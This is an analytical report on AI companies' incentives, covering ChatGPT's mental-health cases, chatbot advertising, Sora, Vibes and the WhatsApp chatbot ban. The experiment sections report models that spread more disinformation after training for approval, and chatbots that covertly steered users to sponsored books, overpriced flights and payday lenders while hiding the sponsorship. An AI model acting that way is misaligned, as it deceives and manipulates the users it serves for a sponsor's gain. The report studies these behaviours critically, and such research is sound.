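In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching ChatGPT for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, although the company had the conversations and could have looked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. By November, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. These cases don't show how common such crises were, or how many would have happened without ChatGPT.

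In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take breaks and released GPT-5, a new default model that was less validating and more willing to challenge delusions. It later began searching for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and offered parents alerts if their children appeared to be planning to hurt themselves. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford tested GPT-5 in October and found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

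OpenAI also estimated that in any given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% expressed suicidal intent, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. OpenAI made the estimates after releasing GPT-5, so they are weak evidence of the effect of HH or GG.

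Only a company with access to the conversations could produce such figures. A developer that sells its model to hundreds of separate apps would find it much harder to track the same person from week to week. Owning ChatGPT therefore let OpenAI study the problem, but the company didn't start doing so on this scale until after months of complaints and a lawsuit.

Making ChatGPT safer lost it some goodwill. Users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, and the Code Orange message suggests that managers saw this as a threat to growth. In terms of the earlier economic game, e was above zero because some safety improvements reduced engagement.

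OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and it kept to that decision when users protested again. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day and estimates that this was about 100,000 people. If the percentage refers to all weekly users, the number would be closer to 800,000. OpenAI was willing to anger some of its most attached users, but it gave up fairly little by doing so, and a company saves money and effort when it stops running an old model.

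### Training a model on its audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when training rewards a model for pleasing an audience. In the paper's best-known result, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

The researchers used two small open-weight models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. They gave each model news articles and had it write competing social media posts about them. Twenty simulated readers, each a different character played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then commented on the posts and chose the one they preferred.

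El and Zou trained the models in two ways. The first used the posts that most readers chose, along with the reasoning that led to those posts. The second also taught the models to predict the readers' comments. The trained models then wrote posts about 1,024 new articles, and these posts competed with posts from the original models. GPT-4o, a stronger model, checked the posts for disinformation.

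| Model | Training | Win rate against original | Posts with disinformation, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | Choices only | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Qwen | Choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama | Choices only | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Llama | Choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The second row gives the headline result. The 7.5-percentage-point rise in "engagement" means that simulated readers preferred the trained model's posts 57.5% of the time, when an even match would give 50%. The 188.6% is the increase in the share of posts in which the checker found disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79%, so it still found none in more than 95% of posts. Llama became both more popular and more accurate.

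Other harms increased more consistently. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became more common in all four cases, although they remained below 2%. El and Zou also had the models write sales pitches and election messages. Across all three settings, harmful behaviour increased on average in nine of ten comparisons between models and methods, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

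The simulated audience limits what we can infer about real platforms. The experiment measures which posts GPT-4o mini chooses when it plays a reader, and people may choose differently. The simulated readers made a single choice between two posts, so they could not come back the next day, stop trusting an account or learn from someone else that a post was false. The experiment also left out pressures such as advertisers and lawsuits, which give real platform owners reasons to avoid falsehoods.

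The results also depend on what the checker counts as disinformation. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the checker counted it as disinformation when the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. That is an error, but a much less serious one than inventing the attack.

El and Zou tested one result on people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, and participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). So training a model to please simulated shoppers can make it more persuasive to real ones. They did not repeat this test for social media posts, which the 188.6% figure comes from.

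The GPT-4o update is therefore better evidence about ChatGPT than the simulation is, because it involved real users and a real product, although OpenAI changed several things at once. The simulation is useful mainly because it suggests that rewarding approval can damage accuracy as well as tone, at least in some models.

### Who sees ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI set out its advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), before it showed any ads. It promised to label ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. It also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, let users turn off personalised ads and always offer a way to avoid ads. In its last principle, OpenAI said that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

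The first test began in the US on 9 February. Ads appeared below answers for logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that cost $8 a month in the US. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans, and the plans for businesses and schools, had no ads. Free users could opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

OpenAI matched each ad to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user had responded to. Someone asking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. The company said it would not show ads to people it believed were under 18, or place them near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics.

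In March OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. It did not give the figures or explain the measures. It then announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August it had launched ads in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

By the end of August, ads were available in more than 40 countries and earning an annualised $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI was about to let advertisers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa buy ads directly. As noted earlier, annualised ad revenue reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, still a small share of OpenAI's revenue.

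ChatGPT has more than one billion weekly users, so $3 billion a year in ad revenue is at most $3 per user. A Go subscription at the US price brings in $96 a year. Not everyone sees ads, so the average must be higher among users who do, but OpenAI still gains far more when a free user subscribes than when that person sees a few more ads.

### Does separating ads protect the answers?

OpenAI argues that a labelled ad below an answer does not affect the answer. It says the model writes the answer to be as helpful as possible, and a separate system picks the ad. If ChatGPT works this way, an advertiser cannot pay for a better review, and users can ignore the ad as they would on any website.

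In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) reviewed the official documents of major AI services in May 2026. Microsoft says Copilot also separates ads from its answers, and Google says it labels the ads that appear around or within its AI answers. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. Qiu and Mei found no company that publicly described letting advertisers bid to put sponsored material into the text of an answer.

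The main objection is that ads can change the developer's goals even if no advertiser influences an answer. Before OpenAI sold ads, an extra message from a free user took computing power and earned nothing unless the person later subscribed. Now the message can carry an ad, which gives OpenAI a reason to want more use from people who will never pay. It could encourage that use through the model's tone, its memory or how often it asks follow-up questions.

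Advisor Perspectives (2026) published a commentary arguing that the pledge not to optimise for time spent would be the hardest of OpenAI's promises to keep. It is reasonable to compare OpenAI with social networks, but their incentives are not identical. OpenAI says advertisers in most campaigns now either pay by the click or aim for a particular outcome, such as a sale, so someone who compares washing machines for five minutes may be worth more to them than someone who spends all night talking about a breakup. OpenAI also keeps ads away from mental health conversations, which removes the most direct incentive to prolong them.

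However, OpenAI could benefit indirectly. Where settings and local rules allow, its ad system can use a person's earlier chats to choose later ads. A companionable chatbot might therefore earn OpenAI nothing during a personal conversation but bring the user back the next day to plan a holiday, when it could show ads. A target for daily users would fit this business well.

Ads on a paid plan also create a temptation to make that plan worse. In Ji and colleagues' theory, a monopoly would gain by lowering the quality of a middle plan like Go. But OpenAI has strong competitors, and nothing in its announcements suggests that it has made Go worse for this purpose.

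It is hard for outsiders to test whether ads affect answers. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u is the user's preferences and c is the context, such as the conversation. The first term is the chance that the assistant recommends the product when the company has intervened commercially (π), and the second is the chance when it hasn't. OpenAI can run both versions of ChatGPT and compare them, but a researcher sees only the released version. Comparing free and ad-free accounts might help, but the plans could also differ in ways unrelated to advertising.

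This calculation is easiest for a named product. Qiu and Mei argue that influence becomes harder to detect as it moves from naming a product to framing a subject, steering what the user does next or shaping long-term preferences. For example, a chatbot could gradually make people more interested in shopping without ever mentioning a sponsor.

*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes regular independent audits of AI advertising and a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align the model. The separation would make it harder to use ad results in training, but managers could still train the model to increase daily use, which could raise ad revenue.

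OpenAI's plans may also make it harder to keep ads separate from answers. In August it said that it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. In advertising, "native" usually describes ads that resemble the material around them. OpenAI repeated its promise to label ads and keep them separate, and the plans are not evidence that it has abandoned that promise, but they are a reason to watch how it designs new formats.

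### What happens when a model promotes products

In several experiments, researchers studied a more intrusive kind of advertising by instructing chatbots to promote a sponsor's product. OpenAI says it does not let advertising influence ChatGPT's answers, so the results show what such a system could do rather than what ChatGPT does.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent ebook readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In two conditions, sponsored books merely appeared near the top. In the other three, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose those books.

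| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of books a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

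Compared with search, a chat model that tried to persuade people nearly tripled the share who chose a sponsored book. A chat model that described every book neutrally made no clear difference. This gives some support to OpenAI's view that separating ads from answers matters. However, the sponsored books had no labels and were part of the recommendations, whereas OpenAI's ads appear below the answer, so this wasn't a test of ChatGPT's ads.

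Labels had little effect when the model tried to persuade users. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was too small to distinguish from chance. A rule that only required chatbots to label sponsored recommendations might therefore leave most of their influence intact.

Participants did not seem to regret their choices much. Afterwards they could keep the book or take $1 instead, and similar shares kept it in every condition. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions. But the books were free and sponsorship was assigned at random, so nobody paid extra or received an obviously worse product, and people might feel differently about an expensive mistake.

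*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in the role of a booking assistant for a travel company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not require it to. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that was clearly worse value, at almost twice the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

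Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well-off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In a follow-up that varied the commission and the user's wealth, most models responded more consistently to the flight's effect on the user than to the company's earnings. OpenAI and its competitors have since released new models, which may behave differently.

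In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time. When models mentioned a sponsored option, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so checking a chatbot's facts would not catch this kind of bias.

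When told to put the customer first, most models became less likely to recommend the sponsored flight, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still recommended it, often at rates above 90%. A company that wanted unbiased advice from these models would have to test them rather than rely on such an instruction.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the work in *Just Ask for a Table* with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero respectively. People who suspect a problem can easily ask for such a table, but in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, fewer than one in four people noticed any bias when a model was persuading them and they had not been warned.

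The table is less useful when every option is bad. Maier and colleagues also told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, and had a user describe serious money problems. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 95.8% of theirs. In a similar test, Wu and colleagues had found that GPT-5.1 did so 71% of the time.

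The exact percentages depend heavily on how researchers grade the answers. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt at the flight experiment, models appeared to recommend the sponsored option only 4.7% of the time. The AI model grading the answers had run out of space before giving its verdict, so the software recorded every answer as unclear. After they fixed this and two other errors, their results broadly agreed with the original study's.

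In the flight experiments, the biased instructions came from a travel company, not the model's developer. Any business that buys access to a model could write similar instructions, so this form of advertising does not require owning the distribution platform. An owner such as OpenAI can also train the model on which answers lead to clicks and sales. The model could then promote products without written instructions, and an auditor who read only the system prompt would find nothing wrong.

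## AI video feeds: OpenAI's Sora and Meta's Vibes

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI launched Sora, an iPhone app with a public feed of videos all made by the company's own model, Sora 2. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had launched a similar feed, Vibes, in its Meta AI app the previous week. OpenAI shut Sora down after seven months, but Vibes was still running in September 2026.

Meta's apps earned $50.1 billion from advertising in the quarter that ended on the day Sora opened, according to Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). Before Sora, OpenAI had no social network and had not yet begun selling ads in ChatGPT.

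### What OpenAI promised

Sora looked much like TikTok. Users could describe a scene to get a short clip with sound, then post it. They could also remix other people's clips, or record their face and voice once and appear in any clip. OpenAI called this last feature "cameos", then renamed it "characters" after a legal challenge from a company called Cameo.

In its launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here*, OpenAI wrote that it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed". By default, the feed favoured videos from people the user followed or interacted with, and videos likely to inspire the user to make their own. Users could tell the ranking system in ordinary language what they wanted to see, and OpenAI planned to ask them periodically about their wellbeing. Teenagers had default limits on continuous scrolling.

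OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists views, likes, comments and remixes among the data used to rank videos, as any social network might use them. OpenAI could also use a person's ChatGPT history, which an independent video app would not have had, unless the person turned this off. Its rules called for removing hateful and violent posts, as well as low-quality videos that existed mainly as "engagement bait".

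Altman wrote in the blog post *Sora 2* that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better. He said that if they did not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and would close the service if it couldn't fix the problem. But he added that if someone truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", Sora would help with that too.

At launch, OpenAI's only plan for making money from Sora was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded its computing capacity. It blamed many of the problems with other apps on business models that conflict with users' wellbeing. AP (2026) nevertheless described Sora as an attempt to win the attention, and potentially the advertising, that goes to short videos on other apps.

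### Tests before release

Because OpenAI controlled both the model and the feed, it could stop a video at several points. Its filters checked the user's request, then the finished frames and a transcript of the sound. The feed had stricter rules than the generator, so a user might be able to make a video that OpenAI would not show to others. Human moderators reviewed reports and looked for problems the software had missed.

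OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes how the company tested these filters. External testers tried to make the model produce prohibited material. OpenAI then ran thousands of prompts from this kind of testing through a version of the model that did not refuse requests and measured how well the filters sorted the results.

| Type of content | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
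| --- | --- | --- |
| Nudity or sex, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Nudity or sex, with a likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |

The filters were strictest on self-harm, where they missed 0.3% of unsafe videos but also blocked 5.4% of harmless ones. They missed 4.9% of violent videos. At that rate, about 490 of every 10,000 attempts to make similar videos would get through. Most people don't write prompts designed to defeat a filter, but a popular app attracts many who do.

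These test results have no category for copyrighted characters or for non-sexual videos of celebrities who hadn't agreed to appear, and both soon brought complaints. The system card also reports no test of how the feed affected people's mood or how long they scrolled. OpenAI did open the app to its whole staff a week before the public launch, and employees said they were making new friends at the company. That is encouraging, but how colleagues use the feed together is a poor guide to how a lonely teenager might use it at home.

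### Complaints and new limits

Sora reached third place in Apple's App Store even though users needed an invitation, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 is putting safety and censorship to the test* (2025). One popular clip showed Altman shoplifting computer chips.

OpenAI had promised to let people control their own likenesses. Users could choose who put them in a video, withdraw that permission and delete any video they appeared in, including other people's unposted drafts. OpenAI also said it would block videos of public figures who had not signed up. But iAfrica reported that these guardrails were easy to evade. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and the actor Robin Williams, whose daughters publicly asked people to stop. Users also made videos of Mario, Pikachu and other copyrighted characters.

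AP reports that OpenAI restricted videos of public figures only after an outcry from celebrities' families and an actors' union. By February 2026, its removal rules covered living people who had not consented, dead public figures in some contexts, and videos that might infringe copyright.

The people who complained had unusual bargaining power, because a film studio can sue or sell a licence, and a union can damage a company's relations with an entire industry. Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to control how people used such characters. The women whose photographs Grok altered had no comparable bargaining power with xAI.

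OpenAI also took more care to identify where its videos came from than it took with celebrities. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) says that at launch every video carried a visible watermark and hidden metadata in the industry-standard C2PA format. The company also kept its own search tools for tracing a video back to Sora. The watermark and metadata could help people who came across a copy outside the app, though viewers inside it hardly needed them because everything there was AI-generated.

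### The cost of making every video

When someone uploads a holiday video to Instagram, they have already paid for the phone and done the filming, so Meta only has to store the video, check it and deliver it to viewers. With Sora, OpenAI also had to pay for generating each video, including drafts that nobody posted.

Suppose a video costs 50 cents to generate, and the owner shows one ad for every five videos watched. At the 2022 Facebook price of $6.72 per thousand ad views, each video view earns about 0.13 cents. Ignoring the cost of delivery, the video needs about 370 views to pay for itself. (The 50 cents is an invented figure, since the real cost depends on the model and the length of the clip.)

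The average number of views per video equals total views divided by the number of videos made. If users watch 20 videos for each one they create, the average video gets 20 views and earns less than 3 cents. A few popular videos may earn much more, but the owner also pays for all the videos that almost nobody sees.

OpenAI wanted Sora's users to make videos because it thought this was better for them than passively watching. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the app's developers said that nearly all users created something on their first day and 70% did so when they returned. This design choice was expensive, because each new video uses scarce computing power, while watching costs little and creates room for ads. The owner of an AI feed therefore has more reason to encourage scrolling than an ordinary social network, which welcomes more uploads because it gets them for free.

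OpenAI could instead charge the people who make videos. The research firm Appfigures, cited by iAfrica, estimates that Sora earned $2.1 million from in-app purchases over its lifetime. The app had about 4.4 million downloads in November and February alone, so it earned less than 50 cents per download. The revenue estimate excludes any ChatGPT subscriptions people bought for better access to Sora.

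### Vibes

Meta relied on other companies' models when it launched Vibes, so the feed did not begin as a clear case of an AI developer owning its distribution. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta is launching Vibes*, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the image-generation companies Midjourney and Black Forest Labs were partners in the early version while Meta developed its own models. Meta previewed its own video model in July 2026 and said in *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) that it was "coming soon" to Meta AI. In September, Magic Hour, which sells video tools, found no complete list of the models behind Vibes on Meta's product and launch pages, according to its guide *Meta AI Vibes*.

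Meta's advantage was distribution. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) explains that users could post a video to the Vibes feed, send it to friends or share it on Instagram and Facebook. Instagram users who saw a Meta AI video could tap it to make their own version. Videos could reach people on services that already sold ads, even if few people opened Vibes.

Meta's launch announcement was much less specific than OpenAI's about the feed's possible harms. It said the feed would become more personalised, but set no goal for users' wellbeing and did not explain what Meta would remove. According to Meta's help pages, posts are public and people can post only AI-generated videos. Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* tells users to request permission before adding friends to an image or video, although some friends' settings may already allow it.

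The launch announcement did not mention labels either. In July 2026, Meta said that images from its new image model carried an invisible watermark called Content Seal, designed to survive cropping and screenshots. It also said it planned to extend the watermark to video soon. Vibes videos may already have carried other hidden labels.

Meta says its Vibes feed includes posts from "AI profiles" as well as people. If Meta runs those profiles, it can fill the feed without waiting for users to post, and it can make fewer videos and show each to more people. That would lower the cost per view, but it would also move Meta further from hosting other people's work towards publishing its own.

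Meta has given investors encouraging but vague information about the use of Vibes. In October 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that retention was "looking good" and that use was growing quickly each week. Finance chief Susan Li said that people were generating more than ten times as much media in the Meta AI app as before Vibes launched. She did not give the starting figure, so the base may have been very low. Her better-known figure of 20 billion images covers all of Meta's products, not just Vibes.

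Li reported in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) that the number of people generating media in Meta AI each day had tripled in a year. That figure doesn't show how many people watch the feed. Meta began testing a separate Vibes app in early 2026, but TechCrunch's *Meta tests a standalone app for its AI-generated 'Vibes' videos* reports that the company would not share specific numbers.

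Vibes was free at launch, and Meta later said it would test paid subscriptions that included it, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Meta Challenges OpenAI With New Standalone AI Video App Vibes*. Meta also has a more reliable use for video generation in advertising, where its video tools had reached an annualised $10 billion in revenue by the end of 2025. It can therefore apply what it learns from video models to its main business even if Vibes never makes a profit.

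### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, and the service ended on 26 April. Its agreement with Disney ended too, before either company had paid the other, and OpenAI dropped its plans to put video generation in ChatGPT. The three main explanations for the closure are that Sora was doing too much harm, that people were losing interest, and that OpenAI needed the computing power for something else.

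Interest in Sora had fallen. Downloads dropped by two-thirds, from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, though downloads don't measure how many existing users stayed. If OpenAI was losing money on each free video, a smaller audience would have reduced its losses. Weak demand probably mattered mostly because it cast doubt on whether Sora would ever attract enough attention to cover its costs.

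There is stronger evidence that OpenAI discontinued Sora because computing power was scarce. Sora was using a lot of it when all the leading AI companies were short, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* reports that a week before OpenAI announced the decision, Fidji Simo, who ran its applications, told staff the company was pausing "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business customers.

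OpenAI could probably have afforded to keep Sora open. Field (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that the company was raising another $10 billion, which took its latest funding round above $120 billion. But the chips that ran Sora could serve customers who paid more. In its statement, OpenAI mentioned growing demand for computing power and said that the Sora researchers would work on simulations for robotics.

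Harm seems to have played a smaller part in the closure. The day before announcing it, OpenAI published a post about strengthening Sora's safeguards and protecting children and teenagers in videos, which would be odd if it had just concluded that the app was too dangerous to run. The announcement came almost exactly six months after launch, the period in Altman's promise, but did not mention that promise or users' wellbeing. Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI, complained to Field that things seem to change for business reasons and not because of real harm.

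Harm may still have weakened the business case for Sora. Axios points out that closing Sora removed a source of copyright and safety risk before a possible share sale. The limits on celebrities and copyrighted characters may also have made the app less fun, although that effect can't be distinguished from fading novelty in the download figures.

Meta also needed more computing power, but it kept Vibes open. It had a profitable advertising business to pay for experiments. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was $13 billion, even after falling 37% from a year earlier (Meta, 2026), and in December it was preparing its twelfth new app of the year (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta can keep a feed going for longer while it finds out whether people want it, so Vibes' survival is weak evidence that it is popular or safe.

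Scarce computing power limited OpenAI only because Sora's videos were expensive to make and earned little. If the cost of a video in the earlier example fell from 50 cents to 5, the video would need about 37 views to pay for itself instead of 370. OpenAI could then have a financial reason to keep a feed with the same safety problems.

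## Meta AI in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook

Meta could put its assistant, Meta AI, into apps that billions of people already used, whereas OpenAI had to persuade people to install Sora. In 2025 Meta said that more than a billion people used the assistant each month. Because Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, it can offer Meta AI for free, but it still gains when people use Meta AI rather than a competitor's chatbot. In October 2025 it announced that it would remove competing chatbots from WhatsApp.

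### The ban on rival chatbots

Businesses use the WhatsApp Business API to connect their own software to WhatsApp and message customers. AI companies also used it to offer chatbots that people could message much as they would a friend. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot arrived on WhatsApp in late 2024, according to Thurrott's *WhatsApp is Losing its ChatGPT and Copilot Chatbots*. OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025) reports that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there by October 2025.

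On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms for the WhatsApp API. PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* quotes the new clause, which bars AI providers from offering their technology through the API when that technology is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary)" function. An airline could still run a chatbot that rebooks flights, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT. When the ban took effect on 15 January 2026, Meta AI became the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp.

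A WhatsApp spokesperson said that chatbots had put "a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This is plausible, since people exchange many messages with a chatbot and Meta was not charging for the replies. But a fee could have covered the cost, and Meta introduced one in some places. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) allows general-purpose assistants only in countries where the law requires Meta to accept them, so rivals are excluded everywhere else even if they are willing to pay.

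That is hard to explain by technical strain alone. It suggests that Meta valued keeping rivals out more than the fees it could have collected, as foreclosure theory predicts for a platform that expects assistants to compete for its users.

### How regulators reopened WhatsApp

Italy's competition authority acted first. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the ban while it investigated, which protected access for Italy's 37 million WhatsApp users, as PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout* reports. Brazil's authority also secured an exemption, according to Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*.

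Meta let the chatbots back onto WhatsApp but began charging the companies that run them. From 16 February 2026, AI companies paid about $0.0691 for each reply to an Italian user, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation*. In March, after the European Commission objected to the ban, Meta offered 12 months of access elsewhere in Europe for €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the country (Dataconomy).

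At those prices, a user who received ten replies a day would cost an AI company €15 to €40 a month, more than the $8 monthly price of ChatGPT's Go plan.

Meta's other prices also make the fee look high. According to a pricing notice from Meta (2026), the company had charged ordinary businesses nothing for this type of message since November 2024. In the same notice, Meta charges roughly 4 to 5 US cents per message for its own Business Agent, which answers customers on a company's behalf. That price includes AI processing and delivery. Rival AI companies in Europe were paying at least that much for delivery alone and still had to run their own models.

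The European Commission concluded that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban. On 9 June 2026, it ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October 2025. The order covers the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation or June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

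Interim measures are temporary orders that a regulator makes before deciding whether a company has broken the law. The Commission had not used them in a competition case since 2019. Ribera, the EU's competition chief, argued in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the market might already have "tipped" towards one company by the end of a normal investigation. She also said that half of the complainants were American AI companies.

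Meta called the order regulatory overreach and said it let OpenAI and other very large companies use a product for free that many European businesses pay for (Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This objection became stronger on 1 October, when Meta began charging all other businesses for ordinary replies. AI companies in the EEA now get a service for free that hotels and shops have to pay for. But when Meta first charged the AI companies, hotels and shops could send these replies for free.

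Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. One of the main legal questions is whether a chatbot needs WhatsApp. EU law usually forces a dominant company to share its property only if competitors cannot do without it. ChatGPT has other ways to reach people, so WhatsApp may not meet this test, as Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* suggests. But in a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice held that the test does not apply to a platform that its owner developed for other companies to use. The Commission relies on similar reasoning, describing the API as infrastructure that Meta built for third parties and had already opened to them.

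In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that access was unnecessary, that technical pressure justified the ban and that the fees had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The main investigation is still open, so the Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

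As of Meta's October 2026 update, a rival's access depended on where its users lived:

| Users' location | General-purpose rivals allowed? | Meta's charge to AI companies for replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EEA, including Italy | Yes | None since 13 May 2026 |
| Brazil | Yes | Per message since 11 March 2026 |
| Türkiye | Yes | None, from 15 October 2026 |
| Other countries | No | Not applicable |

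Meta had stopped charging in Europe almost four weeks before the order. Hancock reports in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* that Meta had offered a free month in May while trying to avoid an order.

People who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp could keep their conversations by linking a ChatGPT account before the ban began. Those who didn't could not transfer their history afterwards, because WhatsApp does not support chat exports. It is unclear how many moved to ChatGPT's own app, switched to Meta AI or stopped using an assistant. The ban probably did more damage to small companies such as Luzia and Poke, which had fewer other ways to find users, than to OpenAI, which already had hundreds of millions of users elsewhere.

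### Conversations as advertising data

If someone on WhatsApp asks Meta AI about hiking boots, Meta learns about the person's plans and can use the information to sell advertising. OpenAI would get that information if the person asked ChatGPT instead.

Meta announced on 1 October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI products to personalise the posts and ads they saw. The change took effect on 16 December and covered typed and spoken conversations. In Meta's example, someone who talks to Meta AI about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots.

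Users could adjust their ad settings, but they could not opt out of having their conversations used for ad targeting without giving up Meta AI. Meta said it would not target ads using conversations about topics such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation. The policy did not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea at first. Conversations with Meta AI on WhatsApp would affect a person's Facebook or Instagram feed only if the person had linked the accounts. The policy did not cover private messages between friends unless someone shared them with Meta AI.

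Meta can therefore make money from a conversation without putting an ad in or near it. With ad revenue of about $50 billion a quarter, it would gain about $3 billion a year from a 1.5% increase, as much as the latest annualised figure for all ads in ChatGPT. (Meta has not said how much the conversations improve its ads, so 1.5% is only an illustration.)

This gives Meta a slightly different incentive from a company that sells ads beside a chatbot's answers. A short conversation in which someone mentions plans to move to another city could be worth more to Meta than an hour of small talk. Meta gains when people trust the assistant with their plans, so it has reason to make the assistant useful and also to have it ask personal questions. The excluded subjects reduce Meta's incentive to draw out the most sensitive details, though Meta, like OpenAI, can still benefit if those conversations bring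 people back.

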